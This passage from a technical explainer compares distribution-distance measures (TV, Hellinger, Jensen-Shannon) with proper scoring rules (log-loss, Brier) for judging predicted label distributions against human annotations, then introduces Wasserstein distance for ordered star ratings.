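0.7 log(q/(1 + q)) = 0.3 log((1 − q)/(2 − q))

Solving this numerically gives q ≈ 0.82. All three measures therefore prefer a wrong prediction to the right one:

| Prediction | TV | H² | JS (bits) | Log-loss (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.30) | 0.420 | 0.250 | 0.266 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| (0.82, 0.18) | 0.372 | 0.239 | 0.258 | 0.653 | 0.449 |
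| (0.84, 0.16) | 0.364 | 0.238 | 0.259 | 0.672 | 0.459 |
| (1, 0) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | ∞ | 0.600 |

The last two columns don't have this fault. Log-loss is −ln q(y), and its average is the entropy of p plus KL(p‖q), which is lowest when q = p. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the prediction and the label, written as (1, 0) or (0, 1). Its average is Σ(p − q)² plus a term that doesn't depend on the model, so it is also lowest when q = p. Statisticians call such a score *proper*.

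Log-loss also allows a fair comparison of two models when p is unknown. The entropy of p is the same for both, so the difference between their average log-losses estimates the difference between their KL divergences from p.

Baan and colleagues describe DistCE as a proper scoring rule. This is true if the human shares are exact, since TV is 0 only when q = p, but it is false for a single label and can be false for a handful. With two possible labels, average TV is lowest when q is the median of the observed share. If 70% of people would say "yes", that median is 0.8 with five labels per input and 0.7 with 100.

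### Ordered answers

Suppose three models rate a film from one to five stars. Model A always gives four stars, model B five and model C one. TV, H² and JS are all 1 between A and B, and also between A and C. All three stay the same if we rename or reorder the answers, so they don't reflect that four stars is closer to five than to one.

The *Wasserstein distance* takes the order of the ratings into account. TV is the smallest probability that the two models' answers differ, over all ways of linking their random draws. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average gap between the linked answers. On a five-star scale, we can compute it by finding the absolute difference between the two models' probabilities of a rating at or below each cut-off from one to four stars, then adding up these differences. The distance is one star between A and B and three stars between A and C. Dividing by four,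 the widest possible gap, scales it to between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the shares of viewers giving one to five stars are (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3). One model's prediction differs from these shares by moving 0.2 of the probability from four stars to five, and another's by moving 0.2 from four stars to one. The TV from the viewers' shares is 0.2 for both models, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 stars for the first and 0.6 stars for the second.

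The calculation treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five. If that isn't reasonable, we can give each step its own length and multiply the difference at each cut-off by the length of that step. The distance also tends to be too high when we estimate it from counts. Two identical models that choose evenly among five ratings, sampled 100 times each, will appear about 0.2 stars apart on average, so this measure needs a same-model baseline too.
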